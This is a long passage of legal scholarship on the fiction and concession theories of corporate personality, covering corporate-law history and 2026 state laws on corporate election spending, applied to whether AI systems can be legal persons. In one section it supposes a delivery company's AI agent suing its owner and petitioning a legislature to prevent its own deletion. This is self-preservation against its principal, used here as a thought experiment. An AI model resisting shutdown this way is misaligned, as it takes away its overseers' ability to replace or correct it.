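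Section 89 fits AI slightly less well, because there the law transfers capacity to an "ideal subject". A corporation is ideal because it is a whole distinct from its members, and a foundation because it rests on a purpose. A delivery robot, by contrast, is a physical object that people can buy and sell. Savigny never says that the law could not make such an object an owner, but all his modern examples are groups or purposes, and he would probably have found it more natural to personify a fund set aside for the robot's work. A program is closer to what he meant by ideal, because it can run on many machines and is not tied to any one of them.

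If a legislature made the software an artificial person, the software would have fewer rights than many campaigners want, because Savigny's definition is limited to property. The software could own the van and owe money to the bakery, but it would have no vote or family rights, and nothing in the definition would protect it for its own sake from deletion.

Savigny's authorisation requirement counts most clearly against a machine that has received no grant. The machine has no human body to establish its claim to personality. A robot built to look human would have the appearance without the claim, and Savigny wanted the state to prevent just that kind of confusion. The machine also falls on the artificial side of his division, unlike towns and the treasury, because it exists by somebody's choice. His allowance for tacit consent leaves one narrow possibility. On his account, a state might make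 software a juristic person without passing a statute if it knowingly let the software hold property in its own name and dealt with it as the owner. Widespread use alone would not be enough, since the state would be tolerating a tool.

Savigny's account of action is the part of his theory that fits a machine least well. He wrote when only humans could negotiate contracts, so he could treat "a thinking and willing being" and "an individual human" as the same thing. If they are the same, software that the state had made an owner would still need a human to sign its contracts, as a town does. But if something other than a human can think and will, his reason for requiring representatives might not apply to a machine that does so. His text does not settle whether any machine could.

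## Fiction and concession as separate claims

Savigny held both that a guild is a person only by fiction and that the state must authorise it, and many later writers have treated the two claims as one. The American philosopher John Dewey, in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), separated them and found "nothing essentially in common" between them. In his account, the fiction theory is a philosophical claim that a corporate body is only a name, something that exists in thought. Supporters of the concession theory can leave open whether that is true, because they need only insist that the body's legal power comes from the state.

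A lawyer could therefore think the delivery company is nothing more than a name and still deny that its founders needed the state's permission to use it. A lawyer could also think the founders needed permission even though they had already formed something real.

Dewey also gives the theories different origins. He follows Gierke in crediting the fiction theory to Innocent IV, but he attributes the concession theory mainly to the rise of the national state. Kings who claimed complete sovereignty had rivals in religious congregations, communes and guilds. The quickest way to enforce the claim was to treat every such body as a conspiracy unless its powers came from an express grant, and a king could do this without believing that these bodies were fictions.

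Dewey shows that neither theory reliably keeps corporations weak, though people have usually expected both to do so. Under the concession theory, a state can make a generous grant, and judges can read it liberally. Under the fiction theory, a body that has no soul and so cannot commit a wrong has "considerable room in which to manoeuvre". The theories also differ when a company does business abroad. Under the concession theory, a foreign court can ask why it should recognize a personality granted by the company's home state. Dewey calls imaginary creatures "notoriously nimble", and under the fiction theory a foreign court can adopt the fiction as easily as a court at home.

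### Why one theory seemed to lead to the other

In his introduction to Gierke, Maitland explains how lawyers came to join the two claims. Rulers already had the right to suppress unlawful associations. The fiction theory also gave them a metaphysical reason, because an artificial person seemed by nature to need a sovereign to create it. Without the state to give it life, Maitland writes, the corporation would be "no animated body but individualistic dust".

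This reasoning depends on Lucas de Penna's premise that only the prince can make fictions, but nothing in the idea of a fiction supports that premise. English courts made fictions for centuries without a statute. A handout of historical examples in Stern (2017), in *The Ethics of Legal Fictions*, includes the plea that Bordeaux is in London. An English court would accept this as true so that it could hear a dispute that otherwise belonged in France. Stern also quotes the Victorian jurist Henry Maine, who describes how the Queen's Bench took cases from a rival court, the Common Pleas, by accepting allegations that a defendant was in the custody of the king's marshal.

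A follower of Lucas could reply that royal judges act for the king, so their fictions are his. This would save the premise, but it would then follow only that some organ of the state has to make the artificial person, and that organ might be a court rather than a legislature.

The concession theory does not imply the fiction theory either. Maitland compares registering a company to getting married. The state makes marriages in the sense that couples who want to marry can do so, but only by going to a church or registry. Nobody concludes that their marriages are imaginary. Maitland thought that by 1900 the state made companies in no stronger sense. He wrote that the concession theory had "notice to quit" and might take the whole fiction theory with it. But if Dewey is right, the fiction theory could have survived, because a lawyer who no longer thinks a company needs a grant from the state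 can still regard it as a convenient pretence.

### Whether the common law adopted the fiction

In 1911 the English jurist Frederick Pollock asked whether the common law had ever adopted the fiction theory. He answered in a volume honouring Gierke, and summarised his answer in a later edition of his *First Book of Jurisprudence*. He wrote that the common law had never formally committed itself to any theory of corporations, although most textbook writers seemed to assume something very like the fiction. Pollock himself had described the artificial person in his book on contract as "a fictitious substance conceived as supporting legal attributes", though Maitland warns that the phrase does not fully express Pollock's view.

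The law on employers helps to explain how English judges avoided choosing a theory. Suppose a company's directors publish a libel. In countries that had adopted Roman law, an employer who had chosen his staff with care was not usually liable for acts he had not ordered, so a court might need to decide whether the directors were merely the company's agents or whether the company itself had acted through them. In England, an employer was liable for wrongs that staff committed in the course of their work, so a judge could hold the company liable without deciding whether a company can itself act. Pollock regarded this liability as settled. Savigny's theory had denied it, so English courts departed from the fiction theory on a point with practical consequences.

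Pollock wrote that a corporation cannot commit a crime, which looks closer to Savigny's view. But his reason was that a corporation acts only through agents, and nobody can have legal authority to do an obviously unlawful act. That reasoning would apply even if corporations were entirely real.

Maitland says that English lawyers accepted the concession theory completely, and that William Blackstone, the leading eighteenth-century writer on English law, boasted of how strictly England applied it. This is compatible with Pollock's answer, because a legal system can require state authority for every corporation without deciding what a corporation is. Pollock denied only that the common law was formally committed to the fiction, so many judges could still have believed in it. Dewey finds the fiction and concession theories mixed in many American decisions.

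### Four combinations

If the questions are separate, there are four possible combinations of answers.

| | The status needs a grant | The status needs no grant |
|---|---|---|
| The artificial person is a fiction | A newly endowed hospital, for Savigny | An ancient town, for Savigny |
| A real group stands behind the artificial person | A trading company, for Pollock | A guild or club, for Gierke |

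The hospital example combines fiction with a grant from the state. The American lawyer Arthur Machen argued in 1911 that a corporation cannot be both "created by the state" and fictitious, because whatever the state has created is real (quoted in Dewey). His objection works against the view that corporations are imaginary, but not against Savigny as Flume read him. On that reading, the state creates a real legal position, and only the hospital's likeness to a human owner is fictitious.

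For Savigny, an ancient town is a person by fiction, even though it may be older than the state and may never have been granted its status. This position is coherent if custom can make a town an owner without anyone deciding that it should be one. Savigny, who thought law grows out of a people's past, could accept that more easily than a lawyer who thinks all law comes from the state.

Another way to have a fiction without a grant is to treat the company's name as a bracket around the names of its members. Maitland finds this idea among jurists of the natural-law school, who saw corporate personality as a labour-saving device like shorthand, and in later writers who reduced the company to a contract. The members' agreement is enough to create the bracket, but it cannot bind strangers. English businessmen who set up large companies by trust deed, without incorporation, tried to limit their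 liability by warning everyone who gave them credit to look only to the company's fund. A bank that had read the warning could hardly complain, but someone whose car was scraped by the company's van would never have seen it. Limiting that person to suing the company, and not its members, takes a rule of law that the members cannot make by contract. The bracket theory therefore describes partners who share a name, but their agreement does not create a separate person without help from the law.

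Pollock's trading company is a real group that still needs a grant from the state. He thought that a corporation's legal existence is as real as an individual's, and that its legal continuity corresponds to a real continuity of functions, purposes or interests. He also thought that forming a corporation requires the state's authority, which a general statute can give in advance. These views are consistent. Twelve bakers who have bought flour together for ten years are plainly an organised group, but that does not settle whether the group or the individual bakers own the flour.

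Dewey makes a similar point about the English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, whom supporters of the real-entity theory liked to quote. Dicey wrote that people who bind themselves together for a common purpose create a body that differs from its members "by the very nature of things". Dewey agrees, but asks why that should bear on personality. Gierke could not accept Pollock's combination so easily, because he thought the group was already a person.

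The argument that groups are real and need no grant is strongest for groups that English law officially did not recognise as artificial persons. Maitland imagines a German critic asking how English clubs own their furniture. Lawyers said that an unincorporated club was only individuals linked by agreement and shared ownership. If so, members should transfer a share in the armchairs to each newcomer, and anyone who resigns should transfer it back. The critic suspects that nobody does this. Bodies such as Lincoln's Inn and the Stock Exchange could last for generations without incorporation because trustees held their property. American courts had gone further, treating some groups that had failed to register as corporations if they had traded as corporations and others had dealt with them as such.

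These examples show that a group can get many of the benefits of personality without applying for it, but they do not show that it was a legal person beforehand. Trustees protect a club's property because courts enforce trusts. The argument for treating an unregistered business as a corporation was that doing otherwise would be unjust, which would be a good reason even if the group were nothing more than its members. Gierke could describe the courts as recognising a person, while a concession theorist could describe them as granting a status. Because the cases fit both descriptions, they do not prove that the combination is correct, although it is coherent.

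Dewey would drop the question of what an artificial person really is. He suggests that in law "person" could simply mean a unit that bears rights and duties, just as "dry" has its own meaning when applied to wine. He would identify such units by their consequences, since having rights changes how people and companies act but not how trees or molecules behave. This test fits New Zealand's legally recognised river badly, because recognition gave the people around the river new reasons to act differently but didn't change how it flows.

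### Three senses of "fiction"

Machen's objection depends on what "fiction" means. In essays first published in 1930, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined a fiction as either a statement made with full or partial awareness that it is false, or a false statement that people recognise as useful. This distinguishes a fiction from a lie or a mistake. The plea about Bordeaux is a clear example, since the judges presumably knew that it misstated the city's location.

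Statements about legal positions are harder to classify. Stern quotes Fuller's discussion of the old maxim that husband and wife are one. Courts can create and enforce rights, so if they really treated a couple as one, the couple would be legally one and the maxim would be true. Fuller calls the maxim a fiction because courts did not treat couples that way. To tell whether a legal statement is false, we therefore have to compare it with what courts do, not only with the physical facts.

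Dewey gives an example of the opposite kind. The common law called an illegitimate boy *filius nullius*, nobody's son. Judges meant that he lacked the rights of a legitimate son, which accurately described his legal position. They did not think that he had no biological father. Petroski (2013), in *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language*, points out that Fuller saw legal fictions as one case of something common to many specialised languages. She writes that later scholars have concentrated on finding more fictions or disputing his classification.

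A second sense comes from the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, whose *The Philosophy of "As If"* appeared in 1911. He defined a fiction as an assumption that people reason from because it is useful, although they know it does not match reality. Unlike a hypothesis, it need not turn out to be true. For example, if a landowner leaves a dangerous machine where a child comes in and gets hurt, the law treats the landowner as having invited the child and makes him liable. The rule can work without anyone claiming that he invited the child, because an instruction to treat the child as a guest is neither true nor false.

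In the third sense, a fiction is something made. Dewey reports that Pollock took the Latin *fingere* this way. Machen made the same point about the word "artificial", writing that "an artificial lake is not an imaginary lake". Dewey imagines a group of married women forming a corporation at a time when the common law did not let married women make contracts. If the law allowed the corporation to exist, the corporation could make contracts although none of its members could, so the law would have made a capacity that did not exist before.

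Machen also saw a practical danger in treating corporate personality as imaginary, because lawyers who can imagine that a company is a person can also imagine that it has a mind or any other attribute.

### An AI system and its account

Suppose the delivery software pays for fuel and repairs from an account holding £8,000. The company is the bank's customer. An engineer says, "This AI system owns the account."

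Under present law the sentence is false, because the company owns the account. If the engineer knows this and is using a convenient shorthand, the sentence is a fiction in Fuller's sense, but if she believes what it says, she is mistaken. Either way, the sentence would not be evidence of legal status. As Pollock observes in the *First Book of Jurisprudence*, people attribute a single will to a newspaper or a government ministry without caring whether it is a legal person.

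Suppose a legislature makes the software the owner of the account. The statement that the software owns it can then be literally true in law. Fuller's treatment of marriage suggests looking at what the courts do with the money. If they let the software's creditors, but not the developer's, take it, and make the developer repay anything he removes without authority, the software owns the account. If the developer can empty the account whenever he likes and keep the money, calling the software the owner misdescribes the legal position, even if the statute uses that word.

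After such a grant, the fiction might be that the software is like a human customer. The law could treat a payment as if the software had intended it, without deciding whether software can have intentions. Someone who believes that the software has intentions would deny that this is a fiction, but the two sides could still agree about who owned the £8,000.

The grant would create the ownership itself. The software and the money already existed, but no legal relation gave the money to the software.

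The argument that an AI cannot be a person before a grant relies on this third sense, in which legal status is made. Fuller's sense does not support the argument, because the engineer's sentence is false today only in that the law has not made the software an owner, and its falsity cannot explain why only a grant would change that. Vaihinger's sense shows how a legislature could give rights to something without a mind, but it does not show that legislation is necessary.

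Even the third sense does not establish the concession theory, because private people can make artificial things, such as a lake dug in a field. The conclusion that only the state can make software an owner requires the further premise that only the state has the power to make legal persons. Someone could accept that premise while thinking the software is conscious, much as Pollock required state authority for corporations that he considered real. It could also be rejected by someone who thinks the software is only a calculating machine, but who argues that a developer and a bank should be able to make it an owner by contract.

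## From royal charter to company registration

For centuries, each new corporation in England needed its own grant from the Crown or Parliament. In 1611 Thomas Sutton, a coal owner and moneylender, obtained a charter from James I for a hospital and school at the London Charterhouse. He died that December and left the hospital much of his estate. His heirs argued that the gift failed because no properly constituted corporation existed to receive it. The hospital was still little more than a charter and a plan, but the judges upheld the gift in the Case of Sutton's Hospital (1612).

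Edward Coke, who sat in the case and reported it, explained that a hospital "in expectancy" was enough, because a corporation exists only in the abstract. He called a corporation of many members "invisible, immortal", and added that nobody can excommunicate it because it has no soul, as Durand, not Innocent, had argued. Coke also held that every corporation needs lawful authority from the common law, Parliament, a royal charter or prescription (having existed for longer than anyone could remember). The case is awkward for the real-entity theory, since Sutton's charter made a legal person before there was any working group for the law to recognise.

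William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries* (1765) that the king's consent was "absolutely necessary" to create a corporation, though this consent could be implied. Bodies as old as the City of London could not always produce a founding charter, so the law presumed that one had existed. Savigny later exempted ancient towns from the need for a grant. Blackstone's approach avoids such exceptions to the concession theory, but it also means that no ancient corporation could count as evidence against the theory.

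According to Blackstone, the king could also delegate the power to create corporations. The chancellor of Oxford University held this power by charter and had used it to incorporate companies of tradesmen who served the students. A corporation could end by surrendering its charter, by forfeiting it for misuse, or by an Act of Parliament. Forfeiture could be used for political ends. In 1683 Charles II's government persuaded the judges to declare the City of London's privileges forfeit, and Parliament reversed the judgment seven years later.

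### A grant the state could not take back

George III chartered Dartmouth College in 1769. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature renamed it Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees from twelve to twenty-one, and let the governor and his council fill the new seats. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the officer who held the college's records and seal.

Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) contains the best-known American statement of both theories. He described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". He reasoned that because it is a "mere creature of law", it has only the properties its charter gives it, either expressly or as incidental to its existence.

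Lawyers who want to limit corporate rights often quote this passage, but the college won the case. Marshall held that the charter was a contract, and the United States Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. New Hampshire therefore could not rewrite the charter without the trustees' agreement. The decision shows that a legal person can owe its existence to a grant and still have rights against the grantor.

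Marshall accepted that the British Parliament could have annulled the charter, so the college's protection came from the Constitution, not from the nature of a grant. Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a legislature could avoid this restriction by reserving a power to amend when it issued the charter. States followed his suggestion, and clauses reserving the power to alter or repeal charters became standard.

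Twenty years later, in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the Supreme Court considered whether a corporation chartered in one state could make contracts in another. A Georgia bank had bought bills of exchange (written orders to pay money) in Alabama. Joseph Earle refused to pay, arguing that a Georgia corporation could not make contracts there. Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed that a corporation has no legal existence outside the state that created it and "must dwell in the place of its creation". But he held that it could make contracts in another state through agents if that state allowed it. Courts would presume permission out of comity, the courtesy that states extend to each other's laws, unless the state had clearly refused it, and Alabama had not.

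The bank's lawyers had also argued that it shared the constitutional rights of its members as citizens. Taney replied that members who claimed those rights for the bank would also have to accept a citizen's liabilities. They would lose the corporation's protection and have to pay the bank's debts like partners.

### Registration replaces the charter

A royal charter or a private Act of Parliament was slow and expensive to obtain. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 let ordinary British businesses incorporate by filing documents with a registrar instead. If the documents were in order, the company was formed without any minister considering whether the country needed it. Members remained liable for the company's debts until Parliament offered limited liability in 1855. From 1856, any seven people could form a company by signing and registering a memorandum.

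Some American states had started earlier with general incorporation, under which anyone who meets set conditions can form a company by registering it. A New York statute of 1811 let five or more people form a company to make textiles, glass and certain other goods, with up to $100,000 in capital and a life of twenty years. Connecticut opened incorporation to almost any lawful business in 1837. Critics complained that individual charters went to people with political friends, and many states later amended their constitutions to stop legislatures from granting most of them.

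The case of the London bootmaker Aron Salomon showed how little the conditions required. In 1892 he sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 shares, while his wife and five children held one each to make up the seven members. The company failed, and the lower courts held Salomon responsible for its debts because they thought it was just his business under another name. The House of Lords reversed them in 1896 because the family had met the statutory conditions and judges were not entitled to add others.

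### Whether a standing offer is a grant

It is hard to say that the state decided to create Salomon's company. Parliament never considered it, and the registrar could not refuse to register it on the ground that one man held nearly all the shares. If the concession theory means that officials choose which artificial persons deserve to exist, it stopped being true of ordinary companies when general incorporation was introduced. Founders can also challenge a refusal in court. In 1914 English judges ordered the registrar to register a dental company after he had objected to its name.

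Defenders of concession theory reply that the statute is a standing offer. A town that lets any boat moor at its quay for a fee has given each boat permission, even if no official looks at it. The town can change its terms or close the quay, just as a legislature can amend or repeal its companies statute. Founders have no company until they accept the offer by registering. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), an English court made the promoters of a hotel company pay for wine they had ordered on its behalf before registration. The promoters were already an organised group with a common plan, but the company could not have been the buyer because it did not yet exist.

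This reply may apply too broadly, since the law also sets conditions in advance for a valid sale, and nobody calls the sale of a horse a concession from the state. But a sale moves a right from one existing owner to another, whereas registration creates a new owner. Registration also limits what outsiders can claim from the members, which the members cannot do by agreement among themselves, as those in Maitland's trust-deed companies discovered. These differences make "grant" a reasonable word for what the companies statute does, although it is a grant to whoever qualifies.

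Under general incorporation, the state therefore still sets the conditions for legal personality but no longer chooses which companies receive it. Founders can use registration in ways that no legislator considered, including putting software in charge of a company. The software cannot form a company itself. Britain's Companies Act 2006, for example, lets "one or more persons" form a company, so a founder must already be a legal person.

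### The modern revival

American judges and scholars returned to the concession theory in arguments over corporate political spending. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence most referendums. In his dissent, Justice William Rehnquist began from Marshall's description of a corporation as a "mere creature of law" and argued that a business corporation does not need political expression to serve the purposes for which states let it exist.

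In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court held by five votes to four that the government may not limit what corporations spend on their own election speech. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that legislatures could treat corporations differently from people because corporations have no consciences or feelings and cannot vote, whatever theory of their origin is correct. Writers often cite his dissent as a return to the concession theory because he quoted Marshall and stressed how closely early legislatures controlled the corporations they chartered, but he wrote in a footnote that nothing in his analysis depended on seeing a corporation as the holder of a state concession.

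Justice Antonin Scalia answered Stevens's history by pointing to general incorporation. He argued that the founding generation disliked the monopolies that came with individual charters, and that modern companies have no such monopolies. That is a fair point about why people feared corporations, but it doesn't show that companies can now exist without a statute.

The political theorist David Ciepley made a fuller case for the revived theory in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), arguing that corporations receive both their personhood and their internal governing authority from government, although private people organise and finance them. On this view, a corporation is more than an association of citizens and does not simply inherit their rights. The law professor Stefan Padfield, in *Rehabilitating Concession Theory* (2014), disputed the common belief that general incorporation had made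 concession theory obsolete.

### Hawaii and Montana

In 2025 campaigners used concession theory to draft legislation. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed that states stop giving corporations the power to spend money on politics, instead of regulating how they use it. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) describes a first draft for Montana that revoked every power the state had ever granted to corporations, then granted back only those needed for business.

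Hawaii was the first state to enact the idea. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), known as Act 11 and signed on 14 May, describes a corporation's existence as "a conditional grant of legal status" that the state can withdraw completely at any time. From July 2027, Hawaii corporations will no longer have the same powers as an individual to do whatever their business requires. They will instead have "artificial-person powers", which exclude spending on candidates, parties and ballot measures, although news reports and editorials are exempt.

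Montana banned corporate election spending until 2012, when the US Supreme Court struck down the ban under *Citizens United*, according to the Flathead Beacon. Mabie (2026), in *Montana Supreme Court upholds AG finding that ballot issue is legally insufficient*, reports that the state's highest court blocked the new campaign's earlier proposal, which would have changed the constitution. Organisers then proposed an ordinary statute, Initiative 194, which voters approved on 3 November by 65% to 34%, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes.

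*Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans’ support* (Bolton, 2026) reproduces the ballot wording, which covers corporations, partnerships and unincorporated associations. The concession argument is weakest for the last two. An unincorporated club exists because its members agreed to form it, and the state may have granted it nothing that the state could now withhold. Ballotpedia summarises the initiative as applying to entities that owe their existence, legal status or limited liability to state law, and many clubs would not fit that description.

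Opponents have challenged both laws in federal court on First Amendment free-speech grounds. In Hawaii, the Grassroot Institute, a think tank, sued in June and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in September. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), written for a group that supports the Act, reports that one judge has both cases and had not ruled on either request to block the law by 13 November. The Montana Republican Party and several non-profit groups sued on election night. *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court* (Ambarian, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general will not defend the initiative, and its sponsors have asked to defend it themselves. Supporters have passed one law through a legislature and the other by popular vote, but no court has yet decided whether the theory can do what they want.

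### The powers to define, condition and revoke

The concession theory lets the grantor define what an artificial person can do. English corporations long needed a separate royal licence to acquire land. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), a company registered to make railway carriages had agreed to finance a railway in Belgium. The House of Lords held the contract void because it fell outside the company's registered purposes, and even unanimous shareholder approval could not have made it valid. Act 11 similarly makes any corporate spending on elections void.

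Moore told Montana Free Press, in a story republished by the Free Speech Center, that no court had ever held that a state "has to give the capacity to spend in politics". He is probably right that the Supreme Court has not decided the question in that form. But if defining a power were always enough to avoid the First Amendment, a state could declare that corporations have no power to criticise the governor. Most newspapers belong to corporations, and on this reasoning the legislature could withdraw their exemption. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) makes the related objection that Hawaii has merely reclassified political speech as a "power". The penalties support this objection, since a pure limit on powers would make a payment void without punishing the company. Defenders can answer that forfeiture for exceeding a charter goes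 back to Blackstone's time.

Deciding which powers state company law must include would also be a large step for the Court. In Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, a commentator named Greenwood doubts that even the present justices would say the First Amendment "constitutionalizes corporate law".

A grantor can also attach conditions, such as filing accounts or paying an annual fee, but American courts do not allow every condition. Arkansas once cancelled the licence of any out-of-state company that moved a lawsuit from state to federal court, and in 1922 the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a company give up that constitutional right in return for permission to do business. The majority in *Citizens United* likewise refused to let states make corporations give up speech rights in return for corporate advantages. In Act 11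 the Hawaii legislature points to a condition that has survived, the federal rule that tax-exempt charities may not campaign in elections. The comparison is imperfect because a charity that gives up its tax exemption can still exist and speak, whereas Hawaii has attached its limit to corporate status itself.

The power to define or condition is harder to use against a company from another state, because that other state created it. Under Taney's opinion, a state may exclude such a company or admit it on terms, but the Arkansas case limits those terms. Hawaii's legislature applied the spending ban to outside companies and provided that the whole Act becomes invalid if a court strikes down or limits that part in a final ruling. It presumably did not want to stop local companies from spending while outside ones continued.

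Finally, the state can revoke what it granted. Hawaii's legislature relies on a clause in the state constitution that makes every grant of special privileges revocable, the kind of reservation Story had recommended. In Montana, a body that breaks the new rule loses its privileges to do business, but may get them back if it gives up the money involved and certifies that it will comply.

Revocation does not entitle the state to everything the artificial person owned. Blackstone described a rule under which a dissolved corporation's land went back to the donor and its debts disappeared. American law was different by the 1880s, when the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal the charter of a Boston freight railway under a power it had reserved, but held that the repeal left the company's property and contract rights intact for its shareholders and creditors. A legislature that made the delivery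 software a legal person could reserve a similar power to end its status. The software's creditors could then claim from its £8,000, but it would have no shareholders, so the statute would have to specify who receives the rest.

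## The argument that an AI cannot be a person without a grant

Lawyers who apply the two theories to AI usually reason from the company to the machine. The delivery company had no legal personality until its founders registered it. Nobody has registered or chartered the software that plans its routes, so the software presumably has none either. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Only human beings are legal persons without a grant from the state.
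2. An AI system is not a human being.
3. No state has granted legal personality to an AI system.
4. So no AI system is a legal person.

It is tempting to add two further conclusions:

5. Whether an AI system ever becomes a legal person is purely a matter of legislative will.
6. Until there is a grant, any claim to legal personality for an AI system is incoherent.

Step 4 follows from the first three. An AI system could be a legal person only if it were a human being or had received a grant, and steps 2 and 3 rule out both. Anyone who thinks an AI system is already a legal person therefore has to reject one of the premises.

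Step 1 combines the fiction theory's claim about human beings with the concession theory's claim about everything else. Savigny's ancient towns are an exception to it, because they needed no act of the state. The argument still works if step 1 covers only non-human things that people deliberately set up, which include software but not old towns. It would also work if human personality came from a grant too, because AI systems would still lack one.

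Step 2 is true as long as "human being" is a biological term. People who think a sufficiently humanlike machine already has a natural person's status are disputing step 1.

Step 3 describes the law at a particular time, and a single statute could make it false. Whether it is true also depends on who can make a grant. On a narrow version of the concession theory, only the legislature, or someone it authorises, can do so. On a broad version, any organ of the state can, including a court. If a judge declared the delivery software a person, step 3 would become false on the broad version but remain true on the narrow one, on which the judge would have made a mistake.

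The two further conclusions, steps 5 and 6, need extra premises. Step 5 needs the premises that the narrow version of the concession theory is correct and that no constitution restrains the legislature on this point. It needs much more than that if "purely" means that no reasons bear on the choice. Step 6 needs the premise that everyone who claims personality for something is asserting that it already has it.

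### Who holds which part

In 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for patents in Britain, Europe and the United States, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, describes how all three patent offices refused. The European Patent Office relied on step 4, reasoning that AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot have the rights that come from being an inventor. The British office accepted that DABUS had created the inventions, but refused because the statute required the inventor to be a natural person. Both offices would have refused a more capable AI system for the same reasons.

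Chesterman also accepts step 4. He treats fiction and concession as a single theory, which matters little here because step 1 draws on both. In the 2026 chapter he says that the law "can conjure persons at will", and he does not confine this power to legislatures. One future option he lists is a statute reserving legal personality for human beings and their institutions, partly to prevent "judicial drift". That worry makes sense only if judges might otherwise extend personality themselves.

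Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that a legal system can confer personality on almost anything when this suits its purposes, without evidence about the thing's inner qualities. Some of their examples involve bodies other than legislatures. A group of states created the Bank for International Settlements by treaty in 1930, and an arbitral tribunal later confirmed that it was a person in international law. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations could bring a claim against a state, because the United Nations was an international person whose rights depended on its purposes. These cases fit the broad version of the concession theory much better than the narrow one.

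The lawyer Turner, in *Robot Rules* (2019), likewise calls legal personality a fiction and a tool for furthering a society's aims. But he thinks granting it to AI could be an elegant way to settle who is responsible for what AI does, or to support an AI's moral rights if it has any. Bryson and her co-authors start from nearly the same account and recommend never granting it to AI, so the fiction theory evidently does not settle whether AI should have legal personality.

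In the influential paper *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Solum reduces the question of whether something should be a legal person to whether it can and should have a set of legal rights and duties. Solum also says that nobody can rule out "on conceptual grounds" that AIs should have constitutional rights. This contradicts step 6, which the other writers don't defend.

### Four meanings of "cannot be claimed"

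Much of Step 6's appeal comes from the word "claim", which covers several different acts. Suppose the delivery company decides to delete its software and install a rival product. The software, an agent with access to email and the local court's electronic filing system, sues the company and asks a judge to stop the deletion. When that fails, a retired engineer who used to work on the software files a second suit on its behalf. When that fails too, the engineer and the software each petition the legislature.

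On the mildest reading, "cannot be claimed" means that the software has no present right, which follows directly from step 4. If the software tells the judge that it has a right not to be deleted, it is wrong, just as a man would be wrong if he told her that he owned his neighbour's house. The judge can understand both statements and reject them. A statement has to make sense before it can be false, so this reading does not support the charge of incoherence.

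The software might still have some protection. If the bakery were suing the company over missed deliveries, it could ask the court to order the company to keep the software as evidence, but the right to insist on this would belong to the bakery. Chesterman expects that legislatures will eventually protect "social robots", machines designed to provoke an emotional response in people, with laws like those against cruelty to animals. Such laws could stop an owner from destroying a robot, but they would not make the robot a person.

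A second reading is that the software cannot be a party to a lawsuit. This is probably true today, but it depends on the rules of procedure as well as on step 4. Courts sometimes admit parties that are not full legal persons. In American federal courts, an unincorporated club can sue in its own name to enforce a federal right, even if state law does not let it. In shipping cases a claimant can sue the ship itself, and Solum notes that a court can find it "guilty".

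A case about a monkey shows how American courts might respond to the software's suit. The photographer David Slater set up a camera in Indonesia that let crested macaques photograph themselves, and an animal rights group sued him for infringing one monkey's copyright. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the United States Constitution did not prevent an animal from suing, but that the monkey had no case because the Copyright Act did not authorise animals to sue. If courts applied the same reasoning to software, Congress could let it sue by passing a statute. Until then a clerk would probably reject the filing, or a judge would dismiss it. Even if a judge let the case go ahead, the owner's lawyer might raise an objection that Solum imagines, that an AI in the witness box is an exhibit, not a witness.

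The engineer's suit raises a third possibility, that nobody can sue on the software's behalf. The law lets someone sue for a baby, and Solum mentions an Indian case in which an appeal court appointed counsel for a family idol in a dispute over who should keep it. But a representative can enforce only the rights of whoever he represents. If the software has no rights, the engineer has none to enforce for it, even though he is human.

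This result applies only to suits that rest on the software's own rights. If the engineer had paid for a ten-year licence to use the software, he could sue to keep it running, because the right would be his. A legislature could also let any citizen sue to prevent the deletion of certain AI systems. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights and lets anyone go to court to enforce them. In 2011, private citizens used it to stop a provincial government from damaging a watershed by widening a road.

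Suits on behalf of non-humans have been coherent even though they failed. The judges understood what the campaigners wanted and argued about whether to allow it. In 2014, a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person because it could not bear duties. The chimpanzee was one of four for which the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, had sued. Chesterman reports that the court did not dispute the animals' cognitive abilities. When the campaigners raised the case of infants, another court answered that infants are human, which Chesterman calls circular. A judge on the state's highest court agreed that the case should go no further, but wrote that a chimpanzee "is not merely a thing".

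A lawyer for an AI could also argue that existing law already covers it. In Solum's imagined case, the lawyer argues that nobody may own the AI because the Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution abolished slavery. A concession theorist would probably disagree, but the disagreement would be about step 3, because it would concern what the state has already granted.

The last reading, that nobody can coherently ask for the status, fails because every charter and every company begins with such a request. In his petition, the engineer asks the legislature to let the software own property and to forbid anyone to delete it without a hearing. He is asking because he knows the software has no such rights now. Thomas Sutton was in the same position when he sought a charter for his hospital, as are a company's founders when they apply to the registrar.

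A petition from the software itself is less familiar, because Sutton was already a legal person when he asked the king to create another, and no hospital ever applied for its own charter before it had members or staff. The constitutional right to petition may not extend to software, so an official might discard the petition. But a legislator could still read and understand it and introduce a bill, and the resulting statute would be as valid as if a voter had suggested it. Whether the software wants anything is a separate question, and Solum points out that a programmer could easily write a program that demands emancipation. Such a demand would be intelligible, but a legislature would have good reason to give it no weight.

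Step 6 is therefore false if it covers requests for a grant. If it covers only assertions that an AI is already a legal person, those assertions are mistaken for the reason given in step 4, and calling them incoherent adds nothing.

### Power and reasons

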